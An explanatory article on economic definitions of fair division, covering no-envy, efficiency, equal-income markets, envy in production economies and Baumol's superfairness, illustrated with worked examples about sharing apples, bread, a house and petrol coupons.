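# Models of fairness in economics: no-envy, superfairness, reversible transactions and their rivals

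## What is an economic model of fairness?

In economics, a model of fairness is a formal definition of a fair division or a fair deal, precise enough to check particular cases against. Economists use such models where several people have a claim on the same things, as when heirs share out the family silver or colleagues divide up the teaching. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, credits three Polish mathematicians of the 1940s, Banach, Knaster and Steinhaus, with first seeing that dividing a cake fairly is an interesting mathematical question. Many economists, as Thomson (2007) observes in *Fair Allocation Rules*, avoid recommending how to share goods, perhaps because doing so requires a value judgement. Thomson dates the first fairness criterion for concrete problems of this kind that uses only people's own rankings of the goods to 1967, when Foley proposed the no-envy test.

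### Problem, rule and axioms

Kranich (1995), in *Equity and Economic Theory*, explains the approach with two small children and two toys. Each child wants to play with both toys, so they must share playing time. An obvious answer is to give each child each toy for half the time, which is hard to fault if the children are alike in every respect. But if one child prefers the first toy and the other prefers the second, both would be happier with more time on their preferred toy and less on the other, and it is no longer obvious that only the equal division is fair.

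Even this small case has the parts of a full model: a problem, a test or rule, and axioms. The problem consists of the people, the goods, what each person wants and sometimes what each person owned beforehand. A test sorts proposed divisions into fair and unfair, while a rule, such as "split everything equally", selects one or more divisions for every problem in some class. Axioms are general properties that economists think any acceptable rule should have, such as "people who are alike in every respect get equally good shares".

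In what Kranich calls the definitional approach, a theorist proposes a rule and then tries it on cases, as with the toys. In the axiomatic approach, the theorist first writes down the properties a rule should have and then works out which rules, if any, have all of them. Sometimes no rule does, which proves that the properties conflict and that at least one must be dropped.

The models deal with goods themselves rather than incomes, even though money buys most things and is easy to count. Kranich argues that money is only a means to getting goods, and works as one only inside a market. A theory of fair incomes cannot be applied to transplant organs, school places or votes, and it does not explain why a given distribution would be fair in the first place.

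### What is fair, and what people treat as fair

The term "fairness model" covers two quite different kinds of theory. Economists use normative models to define what a fair division is, and behavioural models to predict what people will do when fairness matters to them.

The ultimatum experiment is the standard illustration of the behavioural kind. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and a second player accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. If people cared only about their own money, the proposer would offer the smallest possible amount and the responder would take it. Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, report that many responders across the world reject uneven offers, and that responders end up with roughly 40% of the money on average. To account for this, theorists let a person's satisfaction, or utility, depend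 on other people's payoffs as well as their own. A purely selfish player *i* has utility U(πᵢ), where πᵢ is the player's own payoff, while a player with what economists call social preferences has utility U(πᵢ, πⱼ), which another player *j*'s payoff πⱼ can raise or lower.

The usual normative model has no such term. According to Endriss, work on fair division very commonly assumes that people's satisfaction depends only on the goods they themselves receive. Fairness is then a standard that someone outside the model applies to the division, and nobody in the model needs to care about it.

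Economists judge the two kinds of model differently. Evidence that people do not act as a behavioural model predicts counts against it. A normative definition can stand even if everybody ignores it but, according to Kranich, is weakened if it contradicts our strong views about what is fair in a test case. The distinction is not perfectly clean, because those views are themselves judgements that people happen to make. Proving a theorem about fairness does not commit anyone to its premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* quotes Paul Samuelson, who wrote in 1947 that an economist may properly trace the consequences of a value judgement without sharing it.

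### Ann, Ben and Cal

We can use one example to introduce the vocabulary and compare the models. Ann, Ben and Cal have to share 27 apples and 27 loaves of bread. Both goods are divisible, so a share can include half an apple or a third of a loaf. None of the three grew the apples or baked the bread, and they all have an equal claim.

A bundle is the collection of goods that one person receives, such as 9 apples and 9 loaves. An allocation is a list of which bundle each person receives, such as 27 apples for Ann, 27 loaves for Ben and nothing for Cal. The bundles have to add up to the stock, so the three people cannot each receive 10 apples when there are only 27.

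An endowment is what a person holds before any trade or redistribution. If Cal had brought five loaves from home, they would be his endowment. In the basic example nobody has an endowment, and the whole stock belongs to the group. Formally, an endowment is a starting point on which the final division may, or must, depend. People usually take it to be something its owners may do what they like with, but Thomson points out that this is only one interpretation.

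A preference is a person's ranking of bundles. Ben, for example, would rather have one loaf than one apple. A utility function gives each bundle a number, with higher numbers for bundles the person likes better. Ann values only apples, Ben values a loaf at two apples, and Cal values the two goods equally. Their utility functions for a bundle of *a* apples and *b* loaves are as follows.

| Person | Utility of a bundle | Utility of 9 apples and 9 loaves | Utility of the whole stock |
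|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | a | 9 | 27 |
| Ben | a + 2b | 27 | 81 |
| Cal | a + b | 18 | 54 |

Utilities like these, in which each unit of a good adds a fixed amount, are a simplification. Real people may want some bread with their apples, or tire of apples after the tenth. In *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities*, Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2016) use the same form and give a practical reason for it. Visitors to Spliddit, a website that proposes fair divisions, spread 1,000 points over the objects in dispute, and the site treats the points as additive utilities. Asking visitors how the value of each object depends on the others would be complex with six objects and impossible with ten.

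### Whose satisfaction is greater?

The third column of the table does not show that Ben does three times as well out of 9 apples and 9 loaves as Ann does, even though his 27 is three times her 9. As Bogomolnaia and colleagues note, multiplying a person's utility function by any positive constant leaves the information in it unchanged, because the ranking of bundles stays the same. If we write Ann's utility as 3a instead of a, she makes the same choices as before but also scores 27. If we choose the scales so that the whole stock is worth 1 to each person, the same division looks even, because Ann gets 9/27, Ben 27/81 and Cal 18/54, which all equal one third.

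Going further requires an interpersonal comparison, a claim that one person is more or less satisfied than another, such as "Ben enjoys his loaf more than Ann enjoys her apple". Endriss doubts that anyone can sensibly rank one person's liking for chocolate above another's liking for pumpkin pie. Kranich is blunter, and thinks that when neither of two people is content with their portion, "A likes it better" has no logical support, because people's wants have no common measure. He allows that spouses sharing a dessert will still make such comparisons, and that economists may find them unavoidable in some cases.

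Anyone who wants to help the worst-off person first has to find out who that is, and the numbers in the table are not enough to tell. But giving up comparisons also causes a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts how Hicks, Kaldor and other economists stopped comparing utilities between people and were left with only one principle, that a change is an improvement if it is an improvement for everybody. Most public policies hurt someone, so the principle seldom applies.

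### The equal split

That principle does yield a useful test of waste. An allocation is Pareto efficient when nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Giving Ben everything, which leaves him with a utility of 81 and the others with 0, is efficient because any change would take away something he values. Endriss notes more generally that giving the whole stock to one person is efficient whenever that person always wants more of every good. Ann does not, so giving her everything is inefficient and wastes 27 loaves.

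Efficiency is not the same as fairness, but equality alone is not enough either. Kranich remarks that one could easily create a "just" society by destroying enough resources to make everybody equally poor. Similarly, Ann, Ben and Cal would be equal if they threw all the food away. Economists therefore usually look for divisions that are both fair and efficient.

The natural first candidate is the equal split, 9 apples and 9 loaves each, which gives Ann a utility of 9, Ben 27 and Cal 18. It is inefficient because Ann's loaves are worth nothing to her, so she could make Ben or Cal better off by giving them away, at no loss to anyone. If she gives them all to Ben, the utilities become 9, 45 and 18. If she gives them all to Cal, they become 9, 27 and 27.

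The equal split is wasteful even apart from Ann's loaves, because Ben and Cal can both gain by trading. If Ben gives Cal his 9 apples for 6 loaves, Ben has 15 loaves, worth 30 to him, up from 27. Cal has 18 apples and 3 loaves, worth 21 to Cal, up from 18. Whenever two people value the goods at different rates and each holds some of what the other wants more, a swap can benefit both, and an equal split of everything leaves such swaps available.

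The three should therefore move away from the equal split, but Ann might reasonably ask for something in return for her bread. Suppose Ben pays her *k* apples for the nine loaves. Ann's utility is then 9 + *k*, Ben's is 45 − *k*, and Cal's stays at 18. For any *k* from 0 to 9, nobody is worse off than under the equal split. Ann would like *k* to be 9 and Ben would like it to be 0. Every extra apple for her is one fewer for him, so the Pareto comparison cannot rank one price above another. If *k* is below 9, Ben still has apples that he could swap for some of Cal's loaves, to the benefit of both, but such swaps would not settle how many apples Ann should get for her bread, which is a question of fairness.

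### What the axioms add

Axioms are meant to narrow this choice. Thomson separates those that apply to one problem at a time from those that link the answers to different problems. The first kind includes efficiency and the requirement that nobody end up worse off than under the equal split, which in the example means at least 9 for Ann, 27 for Ben and 18 for Cal. The second kind includes resource monotonicity, which requires that nobody lose if the stock grows, say from 27 loaves to 30. It also includes anonymity, which Kranich illustrates with people trading places. If Ann and Ben swapped tastes, they should also swap bundles, so that nothing about them except their tastes affects what they get. The equal split satisfies all of these axioms except efficiency.

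Anonymity implies a weaker and very widely accepted axiom, the equal treatment of equals. If Ben and Cal have the same tastes, they should receive bundles that they find equally good. The axiom's drawback is that someone must first decide which differences between people matter. Moulin (2016), in *Fair Division of Manna*, suggests that a difference calls for compensation when people are not responsible for it, and for reward or penalty when they are. He then asks who should get the bigger share when the difference is an expensive taste, a handicap or a talent. Ann, for example, may dislike bread, or she may have an illness that keeps her from eating it. Most people would want to know which before they settled on a price for her loaves, but her utility function is *a* either way, so the two cases are identical in a model that contains only utility functions.

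Economists who model fairness must therefore choose what information to admit and which axioms to impose, and they have chosen differently. For Ann, Ben and Cal, it matters whether the resulting precise definitions of "fair" all pick out the same division of the 27 apples and 27 loaves or each pick out a different one.

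## When is a division fair because nobody envies anybody?

The best known of these definitions is no-envy. An allocation is envy-free when nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own. If person *i* has the utility function uᵢ and receives the bundle xᵢ, this means that

uᵢ(xᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(xⱼ) for every pair of people *i* and *j*.

Both sides of the inequality use *i*'s utility function, so whether Ann envies Ben depends on what Ann thinks of Ben's bundle, not on how much Ben enjoys it.

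The equal split of 9 apples and 9 loaves each is envy-free because all three bundles are the same. If Ann then gives Ben her 9 loaves, Ben has 9 apples and 18 loaves. Cal values Ben's bundle at 27 and his own at 18, so he envies Ben. Ann does not envy Ben, because she cares only about apples and has as many as he does.

"Envy" is a technical term here. Economists say Cal envies Ben because he would rather have Ben's bundle than his own. In ordinary speech, envy is a feeling about another person's good fortune, but Cal cares only about his own food. Thomson thinks a more neutral name might be more accurate and mentions the suggestion "permutation-proof", but he keeps the usual word.

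### Where the idea came from

Several people seem to have had the idea independently. Thomson names a precursor, the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, who worked out the test in conversation with the physicist Paul Ehrenfest and wrote a few pages about it in 1953. *Equity in Production Economies with Dedicated Factors* (Kranich, 2017) cites a 1946 version by Tinbergen. In 1958 George Gamow and Marvin Stern posed a similar problem in *Puzzle-Math*, in which three people share some brandy and may disagree about which glass holds the most. Two drinkers can let one pour and the other choose, but three have no such simple method.

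In his 1967 version, Foley asked whether anyone would want to change places with anyone else. Feldman and Weiman's *Envy, Wealth, and Class Hierarchies* lists the papers that followed, starting with one by Serge Kolm in 1971. Hal Varian's 1974 paper gave the theory much of its vocabulary. He called an envy-free allocation "equitable" and one that is both envy-free and efficient "fair" (Hervés-Beloso, Khan and Moreno-Garcia, *On No-Envy and Fair Allocations in General Equilibrium Theory*, 2025). The idea soon spread to philosophy. According to an *Editors' Note* to a later essay by Varian, the ideal of equality of resources that Ronald Dworkin defended in 1981 relies heavily on no-envy.

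No-envy appealed to economists largely because it requires no interpersonal comparisons of utility. The test compares Ann's utility from her own bundle with Ann's utility from Ben's, so the scale of her utility function makes no difference. Envy depends only on a person's private preferences, as *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (2011) stresses. But someone must find out how each person compares everybody else's bundle with their own, which takes six comparisons for three people and 90 for ten.

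### No-envy and the equal-division guarantee

The equal-division guarantee, the axiom that nobody may end up worse off than under an equal split, also avoids interpersonal comparisons. Lahiri (1997) explains the usual reasoning in *Characterizing the Equal Income Market Equilibrium Choice Correspondence*. If society owns all the resources, nobody can claim an equal share as their property, but each person can have a right to veto any allocation that leaves them worse off than an equal share would. Thomson avoids the guarantee's common name, "individual rationality from equal division", because it implies that people are entitled to an equal share.

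The guarantee does not rule out envy among three or more people. Suppose Ann gets 9 apples, Ben gets all 27 loaves and Cal gets 18 apples. The allocation is efficient, and their utilities of 9, 54 and 18 all meet the guarantee. But Ann prefers Cal's 18 apples to her 9, and Cal prefers Ben's 27 loaves to his 18 apples. Ann and Cal are no better off than under the equal split, so Ben gets the whole gain from the exchange.

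In the other direction, no-envy does imply the guarantee if utilities are additive and the whole stock is handed out. If Ann envies nobody, her own bundle is worth at least as much to her as each of the three bundles, counting her own. Three times her utility is then at least the sum of what the three bundles are worth to her, which is what the whole stock Ω is worth to her. For *n* people,

n · uᵢ(xᵢ) ≥ Σⱼ uᵢ(xⱼ) = uᵢ(Ω).

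Dividing by *n* shows that each person values their own bundle at no less than an equal share of the total. With two people, the converse also holds, because anyone who values their own bundle at half the total or more must value the other person's at half or less.

Without additive utilities, an envy-free allocation can fall short of the equal-split guarantee. Suppose two people share ten apples and ten loaves, and each wants exactly one apple with every loaf. If one gets 8 apples and 2 loaves and the other gets 2 apples and 8 loaves, each bundle makes two meals, so neither person envies the other, but an equal split would give each of them five meals. This allocation is wasteful, but Thomson shows that even efficient envy-free allocations can break the guarantee. The guarantee still implies no-envy for two people who like mixtures of goods. The equal split lies halfway between their bundles,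 so someone who preferred the other's bundle would also prefer the equal split to their own, which the guarantee rules out.

### Why efficient envy-free divisions exist

The equal split is envy-free but wasteful. Varian argues that some division is both envy-free and efficient, using an equal-income market, which is a competitive market where everyone starts with the same purchasing power. Kranich credits Foley, Kolm, and Schmeidler and Vind with noting the same result.

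We start by giving Ann, Ben and Cal 9 apples and 9 loaves each, and then let them all trade at the same price. Suppose one loaf costs one apple. Each starting bundle is then worth 18 apples, so each person can have any bundle of 18 items. Ann chooses 18 apples and Ben chooses 18 loaves. Cal likes all bundles of 18 items equally and is content to keep 9 of each. Together they want 27 apples and 27 loaves, which is what there is.

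No price other than one apple per loaf works. If a loaf costs more than one apple, Ann and Cal both want only apples, and each can afford more than 18. If a loaf costs less than one apple, Ben and Cal both want only loaves, and each can afford more than 18. Either way, the two together want more than 36 of the good, but there are only 27.

The table gives the value of each bundle to each person, and should be read along the rows.

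| Person | Own bundle | Value of Ann's bundle | Value of Ben's bundle | Value of Cal's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 18 apples | 18 | 0 | 9 |
| Ben | 18 loaves | 18 | 36 | 27 |
| Cal | 9 apples, 9 loaves | 18 | 18 | 18 |

Nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own, and this would be true whatever their tastes. Everyone had the same budget and faced the same price, so everyone could have afforded everyone else's bundle. Ann could have bought Ben's 18 loaves, and would have if she had preferred them.

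The allocation is also efficient. Suppose some other allocation made one person better off and nobody worse off. The person who gains must receive a bundle that costs more than 18 apples, or they would have bought it already. The other two must each receive a bundle that costs at least 18, because if a cheaper bundle were just as good, they could have bought it and spent the rest on something they liked. The three bundles would then cost more than 54 apples in total, but the whole stock of 27 apples and 27 loaves costs exactly 54, so no such allocation exists.

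The single price is essential. Hervés-Beloso and colleagues cite a 1974 result by Feldman and Kirman that when people start from equal shares and bargain freely, some may end up envying others, even if no group could do better by trading only among its own members. Equal budgets are essential too, because people with different budgets cannot always afford each other's bundles.

The argument also assumes that people don't dislike mixtures, since otherwise there may be no price at which supply meets demand. Suppose two people share four apples and two loaves, and each can use only one of the two goods, so a bundle is worth its number of apples or its number of loaves, whichever is larger. Because their tastes are the same, no-envy requires equal utilities, and the most they can both have is 2. But giving one of them all the apples and the other both loaves raises the utilities to 4 and 2, so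 no envy-free allocation is efficient. Kranich adds that Varian could drop the assumption about mixtures if there are no two efficient allocations between which everybody is indifferent.

The Pareto comparison left the price of Ann's nine loaves open between 0 and 9 apples. The market price is 9, which leaves her with 18 apples in total. The equal-division guarantee and efficiency alone would allow her a total of anywhere from 9 to 22.5. No-envy and efficiency narrow the range to between 13.5 and about 19.3, so the market's 18 is only one of the totals they allow. For instance, nobody would envy anybody if Ann had 16 apples, Ben had 18 loaves, and Cal had 11 apples and 9 loaves. This division also satisfies superfairness, the stricter test that William Baumol proposed.

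The market has one practical advantage over other ways of reaching an envy-free division, which is that people need only respond to prices and never have to judge each other's bundles. Thomson reports a proof that, by a formal measure, no other mechanism reaches efficient envy-free allocations with as little communication.

### One house, two people

So far we have assumed that the goods are divisible. Wikipedia's *Efficient approximately fair item allocation* gives a simple example where they are not, in which two people want the same house. Whoever doesn't get the house envies the one who does. Demolishing it would end the envy but would be inefficient.

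If two people want the same house and have money, the one who takes it can compensate the other so that neither is envious. Suppose the house is worth 100 to the first person and 60 to the second, and the first takes it and pays the second an amount *p*. The first doesn't envy the second if 100 − *p* ≥ *p*, and the second doesn't envy the first if *p* ≥ 60 − *p*, so any payment from 30 to 50 prevents envy.

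They could also toss a coin for the house. Each would then have the same chance of getting it, so neither would envy the other before the toss. *On the Existence of Pareto Efficient and Envy Free Allocations* (Cole and Tao, 2019) proves that an efficient and envy-free lottery exists whatever people's utilities are, provided that any two people may always swap bundles. Such a lottery is fair only in advance, because after the toss one of them still has no house.

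Where neither money nor lotteries are acceptable, researchers weaken the test. Under "envy-freeness up to one item", or EF1, Ann may envy Ben only if removing one item from his bundle would end her envy. When utilities are additive, people can always achieve this by taking turns to pick their favourite remaining item. If Ann picks first, she never envies Ben, because in every round she could have taken what he took. Ben may envy Ann, but not once her first pick is removed, because each of his picks comes before her next one. Two other weakened tests are proportionality up to one item and the maximin share. The first requires that each person would reach an equal share of the total value with at most one more item. The second requires that each person get at least what they could be sure of if they sorted the items into as many piles as there are people and received the worst pile.

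These tests are too weak to settle which of two people should get a single house. Removing the house from the owner's bundle leaves nothing to envy, so EF1 permits giving it to either person. Adding the house to the other person's empty bundle would give them everything, so the outcome is also proportional up to one item. With only one item to divide into two piles, one pile must be empty, so each person's maximin share is worth nothing and both receive at least that. The tests are more useful when there are many items of modest value, such as the contents of the house.

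Taking turns can also be inefficient. According to Wikipedia, researchers first asked how to combine efficiency with an approximate test of this kind in 2016, and the problem has attracted considerable attention since. In 2025 computer scientists were also studying divisions that leave some items out. Because handing out nothing is envy-free, they require a minimum, such as at least one item for each person.

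### When the goods have to be produced

When people have to work to produce what they share, each person's bundle includes free time as well as goods. Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler showed in 1974 that such an economy may have no allocation that is both efficient and envy-free, even if everything is divisible. Thomson reports that their result holds even if preferences are linear and output is proportional to work, as long as some people are more productive than others.

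For example, Dora and Emil each have ten hours, which they can spend baking or resting. Dora bakes 4 loaves an hour and Emil bakes 1. An hour of rest is worth 3 loaves to Dora and 2 to Emil, so Dora's utility from *b* loaves and *r* hours of rest is *b* + 3*r*, and Emil's is *b* + 2*r*.

Efficiency requires Dora to bake for all ten hours. If she were resting, she could give up an hour of rest, worth 3 loaves to her, to bake and keep 4 loaves. Emil would lose nothing. Efficiency also requires Emil to rest if he has any bread, because he would give up one loaf for an hour of rest that is worth two loaves to him. The only exception is when Emil works and gets no bread, and then he envies Dora.

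In the only candidates left, Dora bakes 40 loaves, Emil rests, and they share the bread. Dora gets *x* loaves and Emil gets 40 − *x*.

- Dora's own bundle is worth *x* to her, and Emil's is worth (40 − *x*) + 30. She does not envy him if *x* is at least 35.
- Emil's own bundle is worth (40 − *x*) + 20 to him, and Dora's is worth *x*. He does not envy her if *x* is at most 30.

No number is both at least 35 and at most 30, so every efficient allocation contains envy. If Dora gets 32 loaves, she and Emil envy each other. Dora values Emil's 8 loaves and ten hours of rest at 38, more than her own 32 loaves. Emil values his own bundle at 28, so he would prefer Dora's 32 loaves.

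Mutual envy could not arise at an efficient allocation of goods that already exist. Cole and Tao point out that if envy ran in a circle, the people in it could pass their bundles along and all be better off. Dora and Emil cannot swap, because Emil would then have to bake for ten hours and would produce only 10 loaves. Giving up efficiency to avoid envy is also unattractive. If both rest all day, neither envies the other, but their utilities are 30 and 20, compared with 32 and 28 at the allocation where they envy each other.

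Pazner and Schmeidler conjectured, as quoted by Hervés-Beloso and colleagues, that if the labour of at least two people always commands different prices, there are preferences for which no efficient allocation is envy-free. Thomson notes that efficient envy-free allocations exist if everyone is equally productive or has the same preferences. Piketty (1994), in *Existence of Fair Allocations in Economies with Production*, found a less restrictive condition, which in this example means that the less productive person needs more bread to make up for an hour of lost rest. Dora and Emil violate this condition. If we swap their values for rest, so that an hour is worth 2 loaves to Dora and 3 to Emil, then any *x* from 30 to 35 is envy-free.

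Labour causes the difficulty, because each person's time is different and nobody can consume anyone else's. Kranich leaves labour out of his model and considers production from shared raw materials that people cannot consume directly. He proves that efficient envy-free allocations then exist under standard assumptions, but argues that no-envy is unsuitable even there. Suppose one person likes only the first of two products and another likes only the second. If all the materials go into the first product and the first person receives all of it, the second person gets nothing but feels no envy, because they have no use for the first product. The allocation is efficient and envy-free, but it is unfair to the second person, who had an equal claim to the materials.

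Another response is to change the test. Varian proposed that people should compare bundles only after allowing for the hours they would need to produce the other person's output. Emil would need 40 hours to bake Dora's 40 loaves and has only ten, so he cannot object if she keeps all of them and he gets none. Thomson, following Pazner, criticizes this version for letting productive people keep the whole benefit of their skill. That may be legitimate if they earned the skill through training or effort, but it is much harder to defend if they were born with it. Pazner and Schmeidler later replaced no-envy with egalitarian equivalence, a test that efficient allocations can satisfy much more generally when people differ in productivity.

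## What does superfairness add to no-envy?

In the equal-income market result, Cal values all three bundles at 18, so he envies nobody. But if he liked apples even slightly more than bread, he would prefer Ann's 18 apples to his own 9 apples and 9 loaves, and if he liked bread slightly more, he would prefer Ben's 18 loaves.

The American economist William Baumol built a theory around the difference between a tie like Cal's and a clear preference, first in a 1982 article and then in the book *Superfairness* (Baumol 1988, first published in 1986). The book applies the theory to practical problems such as rationing, utility prices, wage negotiations and divorce settlements. He argues that fairness need not reduce efficiency as much as people generally believe.

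Accounts of the theory differ on what "superfair" means. In a review of *Superfairness*, Porter (1987) says in a single sentence both that nobody prefers another person's share in a superfair division and that everybody strictly prefers their own. A division with a tie like Cal's meets only the first condition. In *A tisztességes elosztás mikroökonómiai elmélete*, a Hungarian article that closely follows Baumol's book, Bara (1998) calls a division "superfair" if nobody prefers another share, which is no-envy, and "strictly superfair" if everybody strictly prefers their own. If someone is indifferent, the division is "just fair" for that person. Because "envy-free" already covers the weak condition, we use "superfair" for the strict one. The equal-income market result is therefore envy-free but not superfair.

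### A range of superfair divisions

Suppose Ann gets 16 apples, Ben gets 17 loaves, and Cal gets 11 apples and 10 loaves.

| Person | Own bundle | Value of Ann's bundle | Value of Ben's bundle | Value of Cal's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 16 apples | 16 | 0 | 11 |
| Ben | 17 loaves | 16 | 34 | 31 |
| Cal | 11 apples, 10 loaves | 16 | 17 | 21 |

Everyone strictly prefers their own bundle, so the division is superfair. It is also efficient, because Ann has no bread to give away and Ben has no apples to offer Cal for more loaves.

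The strict preferences leave a margin for error. Suppose we have misjudged Cal's tastes, and a loaf is really worth *v* apples to him. He still prefers his own bundle as long as *v* is between 0.5 and about 1.57. In the equal-income market result, he avoids envy only if *v* is exactly 1.

But more than one division can be superfair. Ann could have 18 apples, Ben 17 loaves, and Cal 9 apples and 10 loaves. They would value their own bundles at 18, 34 and 19, and the best of the others' bundles at 9, 29 and 18, so this division is also superfair and efficient. Ann prefers it to the division in the table, Cal prefers the table's, and Ben is indifferent. Ann and Cal dispute two apples, and superfairness gives no reason to favor either of them.

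We can work out the whole range. An efficient division can only be superfair if Ann gets some number of apples *x*, Ben gets some number of loaves *y*, and Cal gets the rest. It must then meet four conditions:

- Ann prefers her bundle to Cal's if *x* > 13.5.
- Ben prefers his bundle to Cal's if *y* > (81 − *x*)/4.
- Cal prefers his bundle to Ben's if *y* < 27 − *x*/2.
- Cal prefers his bundle to Ann's if *y* < 54 − 2*x*.

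No-envy imposes the same four conditions but allows ties. Superfairness therefore removes only the edges of the envy-free range, and allows almost the same prices for Ann's bread. The equal-income market result, with *x* and *y* both 18, lies at a corner of the range, where both of Cal's conditions are ties. If Ben gave Cal a tiny amount of bread, the result would be superfair.

If two people have the same tastes, no division between them is superfair. Each would have to prefer their own bundle to the other's, which is impossible when they rank bundles identically. Even an equal split fails, though it would be odd to call it unfair. Superfairness therefore makes more sense as a goal when tastes differ than as a minimum standard.

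### Superfair but worse for everyone

A person can strictly prefer their own bundle to everyone else's and still be worse off than under an equal split. Bara retells Baumol's example, in which a poor person who likes gin and a rich person who likes sweets share 200 bottles of gin and 200 kilos of sweets. The poor person finds 120 bottles and no sweets as good as an equal split of 100 bottles and 100 kilos. Suppose she gets only 115 bottles, and the rich person gets the other 85 and all the sweets. She is now worse off, but she still would not swap, because she has little use for 200 kilos of sweets.

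The example works because she tires of sweets. If the first 100 kilos of sweets and the next 100 were each worth 20 bottles to her, she would value the rich person's bundle at 125 bottles and envy it.

Baumol thought such cases cast serious doubt on the usefulness of superfairness, so he proposed a further test. He called an allocation "superequal" if everyone finds it at least as good as an equal split. This test is the same as the equal-division guarantee, so it can supplement no-envy but not replace it.

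A superfair division can even be worse for everyone than a division that everyone considers unfair, a point that Bara credits to Philpotts. For example, Fay and Gus share ten apples and ten loaves, and each meal takes one apple and one loaf. Leftover apples are worth a tenth of a meal each to Fay but nothing to Gus, and the reverse is true of leftover loaves. The table gives their utilities, in meals, from three divisions.

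| Division | Fay's bundle | Gus's bundle | Fay's value of own / Gus's | Gus's value of own / Fay's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 7 apples, 3 loaves | 3 apples, 7 loaves | 3.4 / 3 | 3.4 / 3 |
| Mismatched | 4 apples, 6 loaves | 6 apples, 4 loaves | 4 / 4.2 | 4 / 4.2 |
| After a trade | 4 apples, 4 loaves | 6 apples, 6 loaves | 4 / 6 | 6 / 4 |

The lopsided division is superfair. In the mismatched division, the two people envy each other because each has leftovers the other would like. But both are better off in the mismatched division, with 4 meals each instead of the 3.4 they get in the lopsided one. An equal split would give them 5 each. Superfairness alone is therefore a poor guide, and whoever uses it should also check for waste.

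### Judging a change instead of a whole division

Governments and firms usually change a price, a tax or a wage rather than dividing up everything that people own. Baumol therefore extended superfairness to decisions that affect only part of what people have.

A change is "incrementally superfair" if nobody prefers another person's increment to their own. An increment is whatever the change adds to or takes from a person's bundle. If everyone receives the same tax rebate, for instance, nobody has reason to prefer another person's.

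With additive utilities, an incrementally fair change to a fair division leaves it fair. If Cal values his old bundle at least as highly as Ben's, and his increment at least as highly as Ben's, he also values his new bundle at least as highly as Ben's new one. Without additive utilities, this reasoning fails. Porter reports that Baumol concedes that a change can start from a superfair division, be incrementally superfair and make everyone better off, but still end in an unfair division.

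Starting from the lopsided division, Fay gives Gus three apples for one loaf. She goes from 3.4 meals to 4, and he goes from 3.4 to 6. Neither would prefer the other's side of the trade. If Fay had gained three apples and lost a loaf, she would have 10 apples and 2 loaves, worth 2.8 meals. If Gus had lost three apples and gained a loaf, he would have no apples and 8 loaves, worth 0.8 meals.

The trade is therefore incrementally superfair, and the result is efficient because every apple and every loaf goes into a meal. But Fay can now make four meals and Gus can make six, so she envies him. In the lopsided division she did not want his 3 apples and 7 loaves because she had no use for the four extra loaves. The trade gave him the apples he needed to use most of those loaves.

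A competitive market could produce the same trade. Neither Fay nor Gus envied the other at the start, but at three apples per loaf, Fay's starting bundle is worth 16 apples, enough for four meals, and Gus's is worth 24, enough for six. If they had instead traded two apples for two loaves, each would have had five meals. Bara credits Feldman and Kirman with discovering in 1974 that trade can lead from a superfair division to an equilibrium with envy.

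Baumol also defined "partial superfairness", which applies the test to only some of the goods. He again concedes that a division may pass this test and still be unfair as a whole. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal get 9 apples each, but Ben also gets all 27 loaves. Nobody envies anyone else's apples, but Cal envies Ben's whole bundle, which he values at 36, compared with 9 for his own.

Besides missing envy, a partial test can indicate envy where there is none. In the equal-income market result, Ben has no apples and would rather have Ann's 18 apples than none, so the division fails the test for apples alone. But Ben prefers his 18 loaves to Ann's whole bundle, so he does not envy her.

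His last extension, "contribution fairness", requires that nobody prefer another person's combination of consumption and labour to their own. Porter reads it as a reply to Randall Holcombe, who had criticized Baumol for ignoring how goods are produced. If we measure labour in hours, this is the test that Dora and Emil failed at every efficient allocation.

Porter complains that Baumol defines contribution fairness but never applies it. In the discussion of taxes, for example, Baumol shows that completely equalizing incomes through progressive taxes and transfers would reduce output to zero. He then considers paying people different wage rates, so that they have equal incomes and still produce something. Porter objects that many people would prefer another person's wage rate, even though nobody would prefer another person's take-home pay.

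### Rationing petrol

In his chapter on rationing, Baumol compares the fairness of different ways to share out a scarce good. According to Porter, Baumol's analysis begins after the government has capped the price. At a capped price, people usually want to buy more of the good than there is, so something other than price must decide who gets it.

Suppose there are 40 litres of petrol, and the government has capped the price at $1 a litre. Hana, who is rich, would pay up to $3 for each litre, and Ivo, who is poor, would pay up to $1.50. The government gives each of them coupons for 20 litres, and nobody can buy petrol without coupons.

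If they cannot sell the coupons, each buys 20 litres. Hana gains $2 on each litre, or $40 in all, and Ivo gains 50 cents on each, or $10. Both get the same increment, 20 litres for $20, so neither envies the other's. The scheme is only just fair, and inefficient because Hana values Ivo's petrol more than he does.

Now suppose they may sell coupons at the going price of $1 each. Ivo sells all of his and gains $20. Hana buys 40 litres, which are worth $120 to her, and pays $40 for the petrol and $20 for Ivo's coupons, so she gains $60. Both are better off than before. Hana would not swap her gain of $60 for Ivo's $20. Ivo would not want Hana's increment either, because 40 litres are worth $60 to him, which is exactly what she paid. Letting people sell their coupons has made the scheme efficient and incrementally superfair, which supports Baumol's claim that fairness and efficiency conflict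 less than people think. An American plan from around 1979 would have let drivers sell petrol coupons on a legal "white market".

The partial test gives a different answer because it looks only at petrol. Hana has 40 litres and Ivo has none, so he would rather have her share. Coupons that nobody can sell pass this test, even though they leave both people worse off. The verdict under Baumol's definitions therefore depends on whether the person applying them counts the money that Ivo received.

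The incremental test also does little to distinguish the saleable coupons from an ordinary free market. Suppose there is no cap and petrol costs $2 a litre. Hana buys all 40 litres for $80 and Ivo buys nothing. He does not envy her purchase, because he would not pay $80 for petrol worth $60 to him. She prefers her purchase to buying nothing, so this outcome is also incrementally superfair. But Ivo no longer gets the $20 he made by selling his coupons. Under either scheme he may also envy Hana's wealth, which the incremental test leaves out.

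*Queues, Rations, and Market* (Sah 1987) compares how well off such schemes leave people. For the poor, saleable rations are best, followed by non-saleable rations, then queues, and finally no intervention. Leaving queues aside, Ivo's gains of $20, $10 and nothing fit this order.

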